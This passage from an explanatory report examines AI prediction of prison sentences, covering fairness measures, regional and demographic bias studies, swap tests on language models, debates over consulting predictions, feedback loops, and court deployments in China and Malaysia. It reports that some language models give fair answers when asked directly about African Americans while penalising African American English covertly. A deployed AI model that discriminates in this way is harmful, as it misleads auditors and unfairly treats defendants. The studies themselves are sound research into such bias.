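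The two kinds of program are most informative together, because the difference between the general prediction for a case and the prediction for a particular judge estimates how much that judge's habits add to the sentence. An appeal court could use this difference to decide which sentences to examine first, though a large one might also come from facts that the judge knew but that weren't in the program's data.

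## Do the predictions treat similar defendants alike?

A program that isn't given the identity of the judge in a case learns what courts do on average. If courts punish one group more severely than another for the same conduct, the program learns that too, which makes its predictions more accurate.

A prediction can be unfair for three reasons. The past sentences the program learns from may already treat groups differently. The program may make larger errors for some groups than for others. Or its prediction may change with a legally irrelevant detail, such as the defendant's religion.

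Each problem needs its own test. Researchers look for bias in past sentences by comparing the actual prison terms of defendants whose cases match on everything the law counts. They look for unequal errors by calculating the program's average error separately for each group. They check whether irrelevant details matter with a swap test, giving the program the same case twice with one detail changed.

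### How an accurate program can be unfair

Suppose 100 local residents and 100 migrants from other provinces commit the same theft in the same circumstances. The courts sentence every local to 12 months in prison and every migrant to 15. Three programs predict these sentences (all the numbers are invented).

| Program | Prediction for locals | Prediction for migrants | Error for locals | Error for migrants | Change if a migrant becomes a local |
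|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 15 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| B | 13.5 | 13.5 | 1.5 too long | 1.5 too short | 0 |
| C | 12 | 12 | 0 | 3 too short | 0 |

Program A predicts every sentence correctly, so its errors are equal across groups. It is still unfair, because it would give a migrant three months less for having a local address. Programs B and C treat everyone alike but are less accurate. Program C also fails the test for unequal errors, but only because it doesn't copy the courts' harshness towards migrants. When courts have sentenced identical cases from two groups differently, any program that predicts the same sentence for those cases must be wrong by different amounts, or in different directions, for each group.

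*LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found Chinese courts tend to sentence defendants with rural household registration more severely than those with urban registration.

Most research on fairness deals with yes-or-no predictions. For prison terms, the question could be whether the term exceeds three years, the limit for probation in China. Sargent and Weber (2021), in *Identifying biases in legal data*, define three standards for such predictions. Demographic parity requires the program to answer yes equally often for both groups:

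P(predicted yes | group 1) = P(predicted yes | group 2)

Equal opportunity requires the model to predict yes at the same rate for each group, but only among defendants whose real answer was yes. Equalized odds also requires equal rates among defendants whose real answer was no.

Demographic parity is a poor fit for sentencing. If robberies make up 30% of one group's cases and 10% of the other's, giving both groups the same share of long terms would mean ignoring the difference between the crimes. Equal opportunity and equalized odds avoid this problem, but they count the court's decision as the right answer, so a program that always matches the court, like program A, meets both standards however biased the court was.

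### Gaps in past sentences

Cohen and Yang (2018), in *Judicial Politics and Sentencing Decisions*, linked about 1,400 judges to more than 500,000 US federal defendants sentenced between 1999 and 2015. The gap in sentence length between black defendants and similar non-black defendants was 3.0 months wider among judges appointed by Republican presidents than among those appointed by Democratic presidents. Women received shorter sentences than similar men, and that gap was 2.0 months wider among the Republican appointees.

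These figures are differences between two sets of judges. Cohen and Yang put them at 65% of the baseline racial gap and 17% of the baseline gender gap, which implies baseline gaps of about 4.6 and 12 months.

The evidence is stronger for the difference between judges than for the full gaps. Many federal courts assign cases at random, so the two sets of judges should get similar cases. The full gaps come from comparing defendants who look alike in the records, and facts missing from the records could explain part of the gaps.

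Within a few years of the Supreme Court making the federal guidelines advisory in 2005, the difference between Republican and Democratic appointees' racial sentencing gaps doubled to 4.7 months. It grew because Democratic appointees narrowed their gap, not because Republican appointees became harsher towards black defendants. A program trained on cases from before 2005 would therefore learn a different racial gap from one trained on later cases.

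Sargent and Weber looked at earlier stages of criminal cases in Cook County, Illinois, and chose yes-or-no outcomes because most fairness measures need them. In their narcotics and theft cases, 62% of black men and 64% of white men got a bond that required no payment, as did 49% of black women and 53% of white women. Black defendants were also about three percentage points less likely to end up with a lesser charge. These raw percentages don't account for differences between the cases.

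Researchers could make similar comparisons for state prison terms with *WCLD* (Ash, Goel and colleagues, 2023), a collection of 1.5 million Wisconsin criminal cases. It lists each defendant's race and sex, the length of the sentence and a code for the judge. The race entries need care because they generally come from the agency that filed the case, and about 5% of defendants are listed as Caucasian in some records and as another race in others.

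### Virtual judges in seven Chinese regions

CAIL2018 doesn't record the defendant's gender or the region of the court. *Equality before the Law* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) recovered both by matching the dataset's cases with the judgments on the top court's website. The paper opens with two phone thefts in different regions. Both phones were worth RMB 4,000, but one thief got six months and a fine of RMB 1,000, while the other got nine months and a fine of RMB 4,000.

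Because it wasn't practical to have judges from every region decide the same cases independently, the researchers trained one program on each region's cases. They used the same number of cases for each program and had all the programs predict the terms for the same test cases. To measure the disagreement on a case, they divided the standard deviation of the predictions by the standard deviation of the real terms. If two programs predict 8 and 12 months and the real terms have a standard deviation of 10 months, the disagreement is 0.2. The researchers then averaged the disagreement over all the test cases.

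They also split the cases from a single region into seven random groups, to see how much programs disagree when region plays no part. The table shows the results for five offences.

| Offence | Seven regions | One region, seven random groups | Men and women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.457 | 0.371 | 0.216 |
| Drug trafficking | 0.487 | 0.304 | 0.182 |
| Traffic offence | 0.553 | 0.127 | 0.251 |
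| Theft | 0.376 | 0.262 | 0.220 |
| Picking quarrels | 0.698 | 0.145 | 0.351 |

Region clearly matters for traffic offences and picking quarrels. It adds less to the disagreement for fraud and theft, because most of that disagreement also appears among random groups from one region. The regional figures barely changed between 2013–2015 and 2016–2018.

Wang and colleagues conclude that gender matters much less than region. Their measure exaggerates the contrast because it compares seven programs for region and only two for gender. If the programs differed only by random noise of the same size, seven would produce a score about 1.6 times as high as two. For theft, the regional score is 1.7 times the gender score, so the number of programs may account for nearly all of the difference. For drug trafficking it is 2.7 times, which is harder to explain this way.

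They also found that courts sentence serious crimes more consistently than minor ones. This may be partly because the measure divides disagreement by the spread of the real terms, so a one-month disagreement counts for more when all the real terms are short.

Wang and colleagues treat any regional difference as inconsistency, because the Criminal Law applies to the whole country. But provinces can lawfully set their own thresholds for some offences, as Hunan did for the fraud in the timber case. Those local rules could explain some of the disagreement between the regional programs.

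### Equal accuracy for every group

Chalkidis, Pasini and colleagues (2022) consider a program fair if it performs equally well for every group. In *FairLex*, they looked for unequal errors using about 100,000 of the Chinese cases that Wang and colleagues had labelled. Their program, a small version of BERT, placed prison terms in six bands, and they calculated its macro-F1 separately for each group.

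The scores for men and women were almost identical, at 60.3% and 60.1%, although women made up only 8% of the training cases. Regions differed more, from 66.8% for cases from Beijing to 56.4% for cases from Sichuan, with the other five between 56.7% and 59.5%. Beijing had the most training cases, but Liaoning had the second most and scored only 56.7%, so the amount of data doesn't explain the ranking.

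A program could have the same macro-F1 for women and men even if it usually predicted terms that were too long for women and too short for men.

### Changing one detail of a case

*LLMs on Trial* is the largest swap test on prison terms. Hu and colleagues started from 1,100 Chinese judgments and listed 65 attributes that shouldn't affect the sentence, with 161 possible values between them. They wrote one version of each case for each value, 177,100 in all.

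Twenty-five of the attributes concern the crime and the people involved in it, such as the defendant's gender, ethnicity, religion, savings and household registration, or the time of day the crime took place. The other 40 concern the procedure, such as the court's level, whether the court broadcast the trial online, and the age or wealth of the judge, prosecutor and defence lawyer. The team left out cases where an attribute matters in law. For example, they didn't vary the defendant's occupation in bribery cases, because holding public office is part of the crime.

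They told each language model to act as a judge, gave it the facts and asked for a prison sentence in months. They summarised the answers with three measures.

Inconsistency is the share of cases in which the answer changes when the attribute changes. Bias means that the change tends to go in one direction, and the researchers estimate it with a regression for each attribute:

ln(term + 1) = constant for the case + α × (attribute changed) + error

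Each case has its own constant, so the regression compares a case only with other versions of itself. An α of 0.10 means the changed detail lengthens the predicted term by roughly 10%. Imbalanced inaccuracy uses the same regression, but replaces the logarithm with the difference in months between the predicted and real terms. It measures whether the predictions are less accurate for one group than for another.

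A model can be equally accurate for two groups and still be biased. In one of the paper's invented examples, a man and a woman are both sentenced to 150 months, and the model predicts 100 months for him and 200 for her. Both predictions are off by 50 months, but the model favours the man by 100 months.

The main results cover 15 models at temperature 0, the setting that makes answers least random. On average, about 21% of answers changed with the attribute, with a range from 7.5% to 58.8% (the paper's text gives lower averages than its table). Depending on the model, between 12 and 39 of the 65 attributes had a statistically significant effect on the term, with an average of 26. The regressions covered 96 comparisons at a 10% threshold, so chance alone would produce about ten significant results. Every model had clearly more than that except LFM 40B, which had 12.

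Most of the effects were a few per cent, but some were much larger. The table shows how four of the changes would affect a 36-month term, calculated from the published coefficients.

| Detail changed | A model that shortened the term | A model that lengthened it |
|---|---|---|
| Defendant is a woman instead of a man | Qwen2.5 72B, 34.4 months | Gemini Flash 1.5, 40.2 months |
| Defendant belongs to an ethnic minority instead of the Han majority | Mistral NeMo, 31.2 months | LFM 7B, 37.4 months |
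| Defendant has no savings instead of a million yuan | Mistral NeMo, 31.6 months | LFM 7B, 39.1 months |
| Judge has no savings instead of a million yuan | LFM 7B, 21.2 months | Gemini Flash 1.5, 40.6 months |

The models thus differed in which group they favoured. Hu and colleagues write that models whose predictions changed with gender were generally more lenient towards women, as human judges are. But their tables show at least five models that gave women longer terms and only three that gave them shorter ones.

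Some effects were more uniform across models. A higher-level court or pre-trial restrictions on the defendant's freedom lengthened the predicted term in every listed model where the effect was significant. Higher courts try more serious cases, so the models may have learned from their training data to associate those courts with longer terms, and then applied that link even when the facts of a case hadn't changed.

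Part of the inconsistency is probably noise, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) tested four models on medical decisions and found that changing the patient's identity altered the decision on opioids about as often as asking the same question twice. The inconsistency score in *LLMs on Trial* doesn't subtract this noise. The bias measure is more robust, since random changes should cancel out over many cases.

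### Were better models fairer?

Neither the newer nor the larger models in the study were less biased. If anything, the larger ones were slightly less consistent. But all the models came out between January 2024 and January 2025, and most were small or medium-sized, so the results don't show how the strongest models of 2026 would behave.

Hu and colleagues also report that the more accurate models were more biased, and suggest that models that learn real judicial patterns also learn the prejudices in them. Across the 15 models, the correlation between average error in months and number of biased attributes is −0.70, but it falls to −0.42 without LFM 40B, which had by far the largest errors and the fewest biased attributes. With 14 models, a correlation of that size could easily be chance. A simpler explanation is that erratic answers produce large errors and add noise that makes any bias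 harder to detect.

The same applies to temperature. When the researchers raised it from 0 to 1, the number of biased attributes fell from 39 to 12 for Phi 4 and from 30 to 12 for Qwen2.5 72B. Randomness in the answers makes a bias harder to detect with a statistical test, but the bias still affects defendants, and so does the added randomness.

None of these models predicted sentences well. Their predictions were off by 65 months on average, while Wang and colleagues' networks, trained separately on theft and injury cases, were off by five to ten months. A swap test on models trained for sentencing would show more about the programs a court or lawyer might use.

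### Dialect and names

A text can reveal a person's background without stating it. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested this with African American English, a dialect with its own regular grammar. They gave language models pairs of texts with the same meaning, for example one with "they be feelin too real" and the other with "they feel too real", and asked about each speaker without mentioning race.

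The models were more likely to convict speakers of African American English. In a hypothetical murder case, they also chose the death penalty more often when the defendant's statement was in that dialect. When the researchers asked directly about African Americans, the models gave much more positive answers, especially GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were trained with human feedback. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that this training hides the prejudice without removing it. A possible contributing cause, cited in *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), is that the programs that score a model's answers during such training often give lower scores to texts in African American English.

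The newest of those 12 models was GPT-4, but later models show the same pattern. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, between January and March 2026. All 19 rated the same message as less professional when it was in African American English. On average, the share of "yes" answers to whether the message was professional fell by 77 percentage points.

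The dialect lowered the share of people the models would hire by about 31 percentage points, while a typically Black first name raised it by 3. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias that is easiest for auditors to check. An audit that only swapped names could pass a model that still penalises dialect. Törnberg's tests had the models rate short texts and didn't involve sentencing.

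When a program predicts prison terms, the risk that it treats defendants differently because of how they speak depends on which documents it reads. Courts write the facts section of a judgment in formal language, which removes most traces of the defendant's speech. Those traces remain in police interviews, text messages and witness statements, which a program would need to predict a sentence before the judgment.

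### Why deleting the attribute doesn't work

Sargent and Weber reject removing race or gender from the input as a remedy, because a program can usually infer such characteristics from the other information.

In the theft example, suppose the program no longer receives the entry that marks a defendant as a migrant, but the courts held 90% of the migrants and only 10% of the locals in custody before trial. The program finds that detained defendants got an average of 0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 12 = 14.7 months, and the others 12.3. It now predicts an average of about 14.5 months for migrants and 12.5 for locals. Almost two of the three extra months remain, and custody appears to be the reason. A swap test on the deleted entry would find nothing wrong, because the program no longer uses it.

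Keeping the entry during training can work better, because the program could then learn to attribute the whole three months to being a migrant and none to custody. The user would enter "local" for every new defendant, and every prediction would be 12 months. This works only if the program separates the two effects correctly, which is difficult when being a migrant and being in custody nearly always occur together.

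Removing a person's gender from a written text takes more than deleting a single entry. In *HALF* (2025), a fairness test that reuses European human rights cases from *FairLex*, the applicant's gender was initially missing for 38.6% of the cases. A language model inferred it from the judgments, which reduced the missing share to 15.1%, and a check of 50 cases found no obvious systematic errors. Removing the pronouns would make gender harder to infer, but occupations, family roles and details of the crime would remain. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) identifies such cues as the usual way bias enters judgment prediction.

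### What it costs to reduce the gaps

Researchers have tried several ways of training programs to be fairer. The simplest is balanced sampling, which uses equal numbers of cases from each group. Group DRO gives more weight to the groups on which the program does worst. V-REx and IRM penalise the program for differences between groups.

Adversarial removal adds a second network that tries to guess the group from the main network's encoding of the facts. Training rewards the main network for predicting the sentence and for making that guess fail:

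total loss = sentencing loss − λ × loss of the guessing network

A larger λ puts more weight on hiding the group. Chalkidis and colleagues tried all these methods on the seven Chinese regions.

| Method | Average macro-F1 | Spread between regions | Worst region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.3% | 3.5 | 56.4% |
| Balanced sampling | 58.2% | 3.1 | 55.9% |
| Adversarial removal | 53.5% | 2.5 | 50.8% |
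| Group DRO | 58.9% | 3.7 | 55.7% |
| IRM | 58.0% | 3.1 | 54.9% |
| V-REx | 58.6% | 3.3 | 54.4% |

No method improved predictions for the region with the lowest score. Adversarial removal narrowed the spread between regions the most, but it did so by making predictions worse overall, and the lowest-scoring region lost almost six points.

Wang and colleagues found a similar loss of accuracy when they measured errors in months. With BERT, adversarial training reduced the disagreement between regional programs on injury cases from 0.251 to 0.160 but raised the average error from 8.1 months to 12.5. They did better by training the part of the network that encodes the facts on all seven regions together, then training only the final layer separately for each region. For theft, the Deep Gating Network's disagreement fell from 0.376 to 0.056 and its error from 6.7 months to 5.2, probably because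 the shared part learned from seven times as many cases. One of the four networks, a CNN, became less accurate with this method.

The method makes seven regional programs resemble one another. It doesn't test whether a single national program treats defendants alike.

Correcting one measure of fairness can worsen another. In one of Sargent and Weber's tests on narcotics cases, adding a demographic parity constraint cut the difference between groups in the share of favourable predictions from 6.8 percentage points to 0.2. But among defendants who got the favourable outcome, the difference between groups in how often the program predicted it rose from 1.4 points to 9.1. Balancing the training data so that both outcomes were equally common reduced most of the gaps without the constraint.

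Programs can also be biased against defendants in general. *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) reports that language models predict guilty verdicts too often. Adding a program that argues for the defence before the final prediction lowered the rate of false guilty predictions on CAIL cases to 21.43%. Making the defence argue harder protects more innocent defendants but makes the predictions somewhat less accurate.

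Giving the program a narrower task may have fewer drawbacks. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool that checks whether debt claims meet a list of legal requirements, quoting the documents as it goes. The researchers ran 155 cases with defendants' names typical of four ethnic groups and both genders. Average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point, which the researchers attribute to the factual nature of the questions. Checking whether a fraud passes the provincial threshold is also factual, but choosing a starting point within the range is not, and it gives a program far more room to respond to details that shouldn't count.

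## Should past sentences guide the next one?

A program that treated every group alike could still be a bad guide for a judge, because it predicts what courts usually do, and courts may usually be too harsh or too lenient. Making it more accurate therefore can't settle whether a judge should look at a prediction before choosing a sentence.

### The case for looking

Chiao (2018), in *Predicting Proportionality*, argues that judges should. Proportionality is the principle that a punishment should match the seriousness of the crime. The argument has four steps:

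1. Courts should treat like cases alike.
2. Judges treat them differently.
3. A model trained on past sentences shows what judges in the same jurisdiction usually give for a case like this one.
4. So a judge should consult the model.

Chiao's program would take the sentencing factors from the judge and return the term that a judge in that jurisdiction would consider proportionate. It predicts judges' opinions, whereas COMPAS predicts whether the defendant will reoffend. It can be built without settling why we punish, because it learns from judges' sentences whether those judges care mainly about desert or deterrence.

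The prediction would be advisory. Judges would write their own reasons and ignore the program in what Chiao calls "broken leg" cases, where an unusual fact makes the prediction unreliable. For example, someone who goes to the cinema every Friday will probably go this Friday, unless they broke a leg on Thursday, which a program trained on ordinary weeks can't account for. Each new sentence would then be added to the training data.

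There is strong evidence that judges disagree, and showing them the usual sentence would plausibly reduce that disagreement. Ryberg (2023), in *Sentencing Disparity and Artificial Intelligence*, points out that judges often don't know what sentences their colleagues give. He grants for the sake of argument that Chiao's program would narrow the spread of sentences, and asks whether that would be an improvement. The four steps show an improvement only if the usual sentence is about right, or if equal treatment is worth having even when the usual sentence is wrong.

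### When the usual sentence is wrong

Suppose five burglars commit identical crimes and come before five judges, who would sentence them to 12, 18, 24, 30 and 36 months. These numbers are invented, since Ryberg gives the argument without any. The model predicts the average, 24 months. If each judge moves halfway towards it, the sentences become 18, 21, 24, 27 and 30 months.

A halfway pull is strong, but dice have had as large an effect on experienced judges. *Challenging Sentencing Guidelines With Comparable Cases*, an article from the law firm Carlton Fields, describes an experiment in which judges read about a shoplifter and rolled dice that always came up 3 or 9. They said whether they would give her more or fewer months than the dice showed, and then chose a sentence. Those who rolled a 9 gave eight months on average and those who rolled a 3 gave five, so a difference of six on the dice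 changed the average sentence by three months, or half as much.

Now suppose that each burglar deserves 12 months. The sentences are 12 months too long on average both before and after the program, and the burglar whose judge would have given him the 12 months he deserved now gets 18. If courts are instead too lenient and each burglar deserves 36 months, the sentences stay 12 months too short on average, and the one judge who would have given 36 now gives 30.

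Ryberg thinks the harsh version is the realistic one. Retributivists, who hold that offenders should get the punishment they deserve, are the most likely to object to disparity as unjust, and many of them also believe courts punish far too severely. Andreas von Hirsch, one of the most influential, held that even the most serious crimes should seldom lead to more than five years in prison. Anyone who accepts that view has little reason to welcome a tool that pulls sentences towards the current average.

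The argument is weaker if the deserved sentence lies inside the range judges already give. If the burglars deserve 18 months, the average error falls from 8.4 months to 6, because the program corrects sentences that were too short as well as some that were too long. Pulling sentences towards an unchanged average never increases the average error in months. *Questioning Blackmun's Thesis*, an article on American sentencing guidelines, similarly argues that under certain conditions guidelines make sentences both more uniform and fairer. Ryberg argues only that greater uniformity may bring no improvement, not that it is always wrong.

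Narrowing the spread could help even when all five sentences are too long, if the harm of extra prison time grows faster than its length. If each burglar's extra months are squared, so that 24 count four times as much as 12, the average falls from 216 before the program to 162 after it. Ryberg mentions this view but doubts that anyone could work it out in detail. It is plausible, since a prisoner can lose a home or a marriage during a long absence that would have survived a short one.

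### Is equal treatment worth having anyway?

A defender of the program can reply that equal treatment matters even when every sentence is too harsh. Ryberg distinguishes relative proportionality, which compares offenders with one another and requires equal punishments for equally serious crimes, from absolute proportionality, which concerns the right punishment for a given crime. Relative proportionality isn't enough by itself, since it would permit 25 years for petty theft as long as every worse crime brought more.

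Consistency with past sentences can't always take priority either. If a court has wrongly given one petty thief 20 years, that is no reason to give the next one 20 years too. Always putting absolute proportionality first also has odd results. Suppose five burglars each deserve 12 months, and courts could either give them all 24 months or give them 12, 17, 23, 29 and 34. The unequal sentences would count as better because they exceed the deserved sentence by 11 months on average instead of 12, even though people who did the same thing would get sentences up to 22 months apart. Ryberg concludes that the two values have to be weighed against each other, and that nobody has explained how.

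The program Chiao describes may not need a full theory of weighing, though. If the average stays at 24 and only the spread changes, equal treatment can break the tie. Ryberg accepts that it would do so if absolute proportionality had strict priority. The problem of weighing returns if the program also changes the average.

He also considers the argument that unequal sentences undermine confidence in the courts. They probably do when the public can see a pattern, such as longer terms for a minority group, but few people may notice differences that follow no pattern. More consistent sentences don't guarantee public acceptance either. Zhang and Xu (2025), in *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making*, describe the gap between consistency and acceptance as a problem for courts that use language models.

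### Predictions that become training data

In Chiao's proposal, the program's advice influences sentences that later train the program. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes this kind of feedback loop, in which decisions change the data behind future predictions. Lenders can partly check such a loop by seeing whether the borrowers they accept repay. A sentencing program has no such check, because it predicts the judge's decision and no later event reveals whether that decision was right.

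In each round of the loop, the program predicts the average of the five judges' sentences from the previous round, and each judge moves halfway towards it. The judges get used to their new sentences and start from them in the next round.

| | Five sentences (months) | Average | Gap between harshest and most lenient | Average error of the prediction | Average excess over the deserved 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
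| Before the program | 12, 18, 24, 30, 36 | 24 | 24 | 7.2 | 12 |
| Round one | 18, 21, 24, 27, 30 | 24 | 12 | 3.6 | 12 |
| Round two | 21, 22.5, 24, 25.5, 27 | 24 | 6 | 1.8 | 12 |
| Round three | 22.5, 23.25, 24, 24.75, 25.5 | 24 | 3 | 0.9 | 12 |

After three rounds the program is eight times as accurate as at the start, but the sentences are no closer to what the burglars deserve. The record no longer contains a 12-month sentence that a defence lawyer could cite. The judges' agreement is also weaker evidence that 24 months is right, because they no longer decide independently.

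This result depends on judges changing their habits. If each judge kept returning to their original view and moved halfway from there, the gap would fall to 12 months and stay there.

Judges' habits also determine whether the effect of a mistake lasts. Suppose a fault makes the first prediction 30 months instead of 24. The sentences become 21, 24, 27, 30 and 33 months, averaging 27. If the judges get used to these, a repaired program will predict 27 and be correct, so the fault has permanently added three months to the average sentence. If the judges keep their original views, the average falls to 25.5 in the next round and drifts back towards 24. A program that updates itself, like the one Jin and colleagues built to follow changes in sentencing, would also follow changes that its own advice had caused.

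### Anchoring and opacity

An anchor is a number that pulls a judgment towards it, as the dice did. Donohue (2019), in *A Replacement for Justitia's Scales?*, distinguishes two kinds of anchoring in sentencing. "Starting-point anchoring" is the pull of a suggested term, such as a guideline range. "Philosophy anchoring" is the pull towards one purpose of punishment. Donohue considers this second kind more dangerous and finds it in recidivism-risk scores, which lead judges to focus on keeping dangerous people locked up rather than on desert, deterrence or rehabilitation.

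A predicted sentence mainly gives judges a starting point, since it reflects whatever mixture of purposes earlier judges had. But two of Donohue's other worries about machine learning still apply. The program produces a single definite answer, and judges may be reluctant to overrule it because the program is sophisticated.

The evidence on how far judges defer is mixed. About half of US federal sentences in 2018 fell outside the advisory guideline range, according to figures that Donohue cites. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, finds that risk assessments have had at most modest effects on real pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that judges often override them. Assuming that judges defer halfway may therefore be too strong for real courts. However, judges may defer more to a predicted term than to a risk score, because a predicted term gives them a specific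 number of months.

An advisory program could also fail because judges ignore it. Chiao notes that judges' indifference ended earlier attempts in Canada to give them systematic information about sentences.

Donohue treats opacity as a weaker objection. Defendants can't examine how a secret commercial program weighs the facts, but they can't examine how a judge does either. US federal judges don't have to explain their reasoning in depth, and appeal courts give them wide latitude. Researchers could at least open a program's code and data to outside testing, which would address the secrecy but wouldn't make a large neural network easy to understand.

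### Reasons and individual guilt

A court must give the defendant reasons for the sentence, and a correlation is not a reason. If a judge had 18 months in mind and gives 24 after seeing the prediction, the extra six months need a justification. The fact that similar defendants usually get 24 months can be one, because treating like cases alike is a legal value. But the defence can answer it only if it can see the earlier cases and argue that they differ. The Hong Kong drug predictor makes that possible by linking to relevant judgments, while a language model that gives only a number does not.

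Paar (2026) argues more broadly that judging requires evaluation and an understanding of society that AI lacks, even when its text resembles a judgment. This is an objection to replacing judges with AI, which Chiao doesn't propose. It also applies to using AI as an adviser if busy judges stop thinking once they have seen the predicted sentence.

Reviewing Korean research in *Governing adjudication with AI*, Choi and Oh (2026) raise a related objection. The culpability principle requires a punishment to fit the individual's own guilt, but a prediction is based on how courts sentenced other people. Two defendants with the same recorded factors get the same prediction, even if something the factors don't capture makes one of them less to blame.

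Choi and Oh want engineers and lawyers to build this principle into the design from the start, along with the duty to give reasons and judicial independence, instead of adding safeguards afterwards. They find that no study in the Korean literature has both an engineer and a lawyer among its authors. They recommend starting with simple models that show how much each fact contributed to the prediction, and treating guilt, the applicable provision and the sentence as separate tasks.

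A report of how much each factor contributed to a predicted sentence helps, but it isn't a legal reason for that sentence. It might show that a prior record added four months, but not that the record justifies the increase.

In *Iudicium ex Machinae*, Thomsen (2020) answers the objection about individuality by arguing that only a few of a case's endless features matter to a just sentence. If the program has no entry for an unusual excuse, the judge can still record a mitigating circumstance, but would also have to decide how much it mitigates, which is often the hard part. Past sentences seem most useful once the judge has decided how guilty the defendant is, because they show how many months courts usually impose for that degree of guilt.

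### A visible baseline

Judges compare cases even when they don't consult a program. Leibovitch (2017), in *Punishing on a Curve*, argues that they rank each defendant's blameworthiness against the other cases they see. A judge who mostly handles petty thefts may therefore regard an ordinary robbery as very serious, while a judge in a violent district regards it as routine. Defendants can't challenge this private scale, but they could dispute a predicted sentence of 24 months if it were published with the cases behind it.

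Chiao therefore wants to compare algorithms with existing courts rather than with an ideal that no court has achieved. *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing*, a chapter in a collection that Ryberg edited with Julian Roberts, replies that one can't call a change an improvement without knowing what ideal it moves towards. This is true of changes to the length of sentences, but it has less force when a change reduces the influence of chance, since one can object to a sentence that depends on which judge was free that morning without knowing the right number of months.

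### Starting from rules

Another response is to stop learning from past sentences. Bagaric and Wolf (2018), in *Sentencing by Computer*, would program a fixed list of factors and their weights. Thomsen also rejects machine learning for this purpose. A program can learn to forecast rain from records of whether it rained, but no record shows whether a past sentence was just. Thomsen would have people write the program from a theory of just punishment.

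Chiao objects that this assumes a sentence is a sum of separate factors, when the same fact may count differently in different cases. A family tie to the victim, for example, might make a fraud worse and a mercy killing less blameworthy.

In 1986, as Donohue recounts, one committee of the US Sentencing Commission tried to base sentencing guidelines on what offenders deserve, and its draft required users to calculate the fourth root of the property damage. Another committee tried to base them on crime control and never produced a workable draft. The commission ended up relying more on data about past practice.

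Ryberg sees a dilemma in choosing which sentences to train a program on. Training on actual sentences is practical but may reproduce the wrong level of punishment. Training on ideal sentences would avoid that, but courts would be unlikely to accept the program if its sentences differed greatly from what the legislature and the public expect. Models built around existing guidelines are a middle option. They follow the legal ranges and the order of the steps, but the Chinese ones still learn from past judgments how much weight to give each factor, so they reproduce any excessive punishment within those ranges.

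### Flagging outliers

A program could also flag sentences far from the usual one only after the judge has decided, to avoid anchoring the decision. Donohue suggests an assistant that alerts judges when they depart from their own past practice or from their colleagues'. Government Technology's *Criminal Justice Algorithm Predicts Risk of Biased Sentencing* describes a model built on about 57,000 US federal sentences from 2016 and 2017 that identifies "especially long" ones.

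Checking only long sentences can also lower the average. If the program flags the 36-month burglary sentence and the judge cuts it to 24 months, the average falls from 24 months to 21.6, and the lenient judges feel no pressure to give more. This helps if courts are too harsh but makes matters worse if they are too lenient, so the designer has to take a position on the question Ryberg raises.

A flag doesn't show that the judge was wrong. Manchanda and colleagues suggest focusing on the bail decisions that simple formulas don't explain, because individual circumstances may account for them. A reviewer should therefore ask the judge for an explanation before changing the sentence.

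## Where do courts and lawyers use these predictions, and under what rules?

Many Chinese courts and prosecutors' offices use software that proposes sentences, and some Malaysian courts have used it since 2020. South Korea has only planned to use such software. Courts in several other countries give judges statistics on past sentences, and the judges make the comparison themselves. Where rules exist, they generally allow software to help a judge but not to replace one. Compliance is hard to check, because the record looks the same whether a judge deferred to the recommendation or would have chosen that term anyway.

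### China

China completed its first AI-assisted sentencing system in 1993, according to Guo and Yang's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in China's Criminal Justice System* (2025). In 2006 a district court in Zibo, Shandong Province, developed sentencing software with technology companies. Courts across the country began building their own systems after 2017, when the Supreme People's Court called for "smart courts".

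The simplest tools return an average. Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *China* explains that in a drunk-driving case, the judge selects factors such as the blood alcohol level and the damage caused, and the software displays the average sentence in similar past cases. The judge may ignore this average. It doesn't show how much earlier judges disagreed, since an average of two months could mean that they all gave two months or that half gave one and half gave three.

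Shanghai's High People's Court built a more ambitious system, called 206, with the AI company iFlytek. More than 400 officials from the courts, the prosecutors' offices and the police advised about 300 of the company's staff. The system checks that the file contains all the required evidence. It also recommends sentences, which it learned to do from the statutory range, the base sentence and the declared sentence in past cases. Published judgments usually leave out the base sentence, so the builders probably had internal documents that researchers using CAIL2018 lack. The University of Cologne's *When Algorithms Meet Justice* (2026) describes the system's core feature as a search for similar cases, and reports that Shanghai is expected to use the system in all criminal cases. Several provinces have adopted similar iFlytek systems, though many courts are less well equipped.

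Judges and prosecutors also use Xiao Baogong, which suggests penalties based on the case information and earlier judgments. The Oxford institute separately lists "Little Judge Bao", which a district prosecutors' office in Guangdong has used since 2022. It is probably the same product, since "Little Judge Bao" is a translation of "Xiao Baogong".

Jiangsu's High People's Court uses predictions to monitor judges. Its platform predicts a sentence from the case file and calculates a deviation ratio between the prediction and the judge's sentence. A ratio above a fixed threshold triggers a warning. If the ratio is the difference divided by the predicted term, a 36-month sentence deviates by 50% from a 24-month prediction.

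Chinese prosecutors have to recommend sentences to the court, and software now drafts some of these recommendations. Guo and Yang describe a system in Jiangsu that writes indictments and sentencing recommendations automatically. It also tracks the number and quality of each prosecutor's cases, which can affect promotions, so it monitors the same prosecutors who decide whether to accept its drafts.

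Evaluations are scarce. The Oxford institute reports that judgments took less than half as long as before with a judgment-drafting system in Hainan, but its results don't show whether sentences became more consistent.

### Malaysia

Malaysia's tool is the best documented because some judges have published both its recommended sentences and the ones they imposed. The judiciary developed the tool with Sarawak Information Systems, a state government company, and a magistrate in Kota Kinabalu first used it in February 2020. In July 2021 the Federal Court's registrar announced a phased extension to lower courts in Peninsular Malaysia, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI in Malaysian Criminal Justice* (2026).

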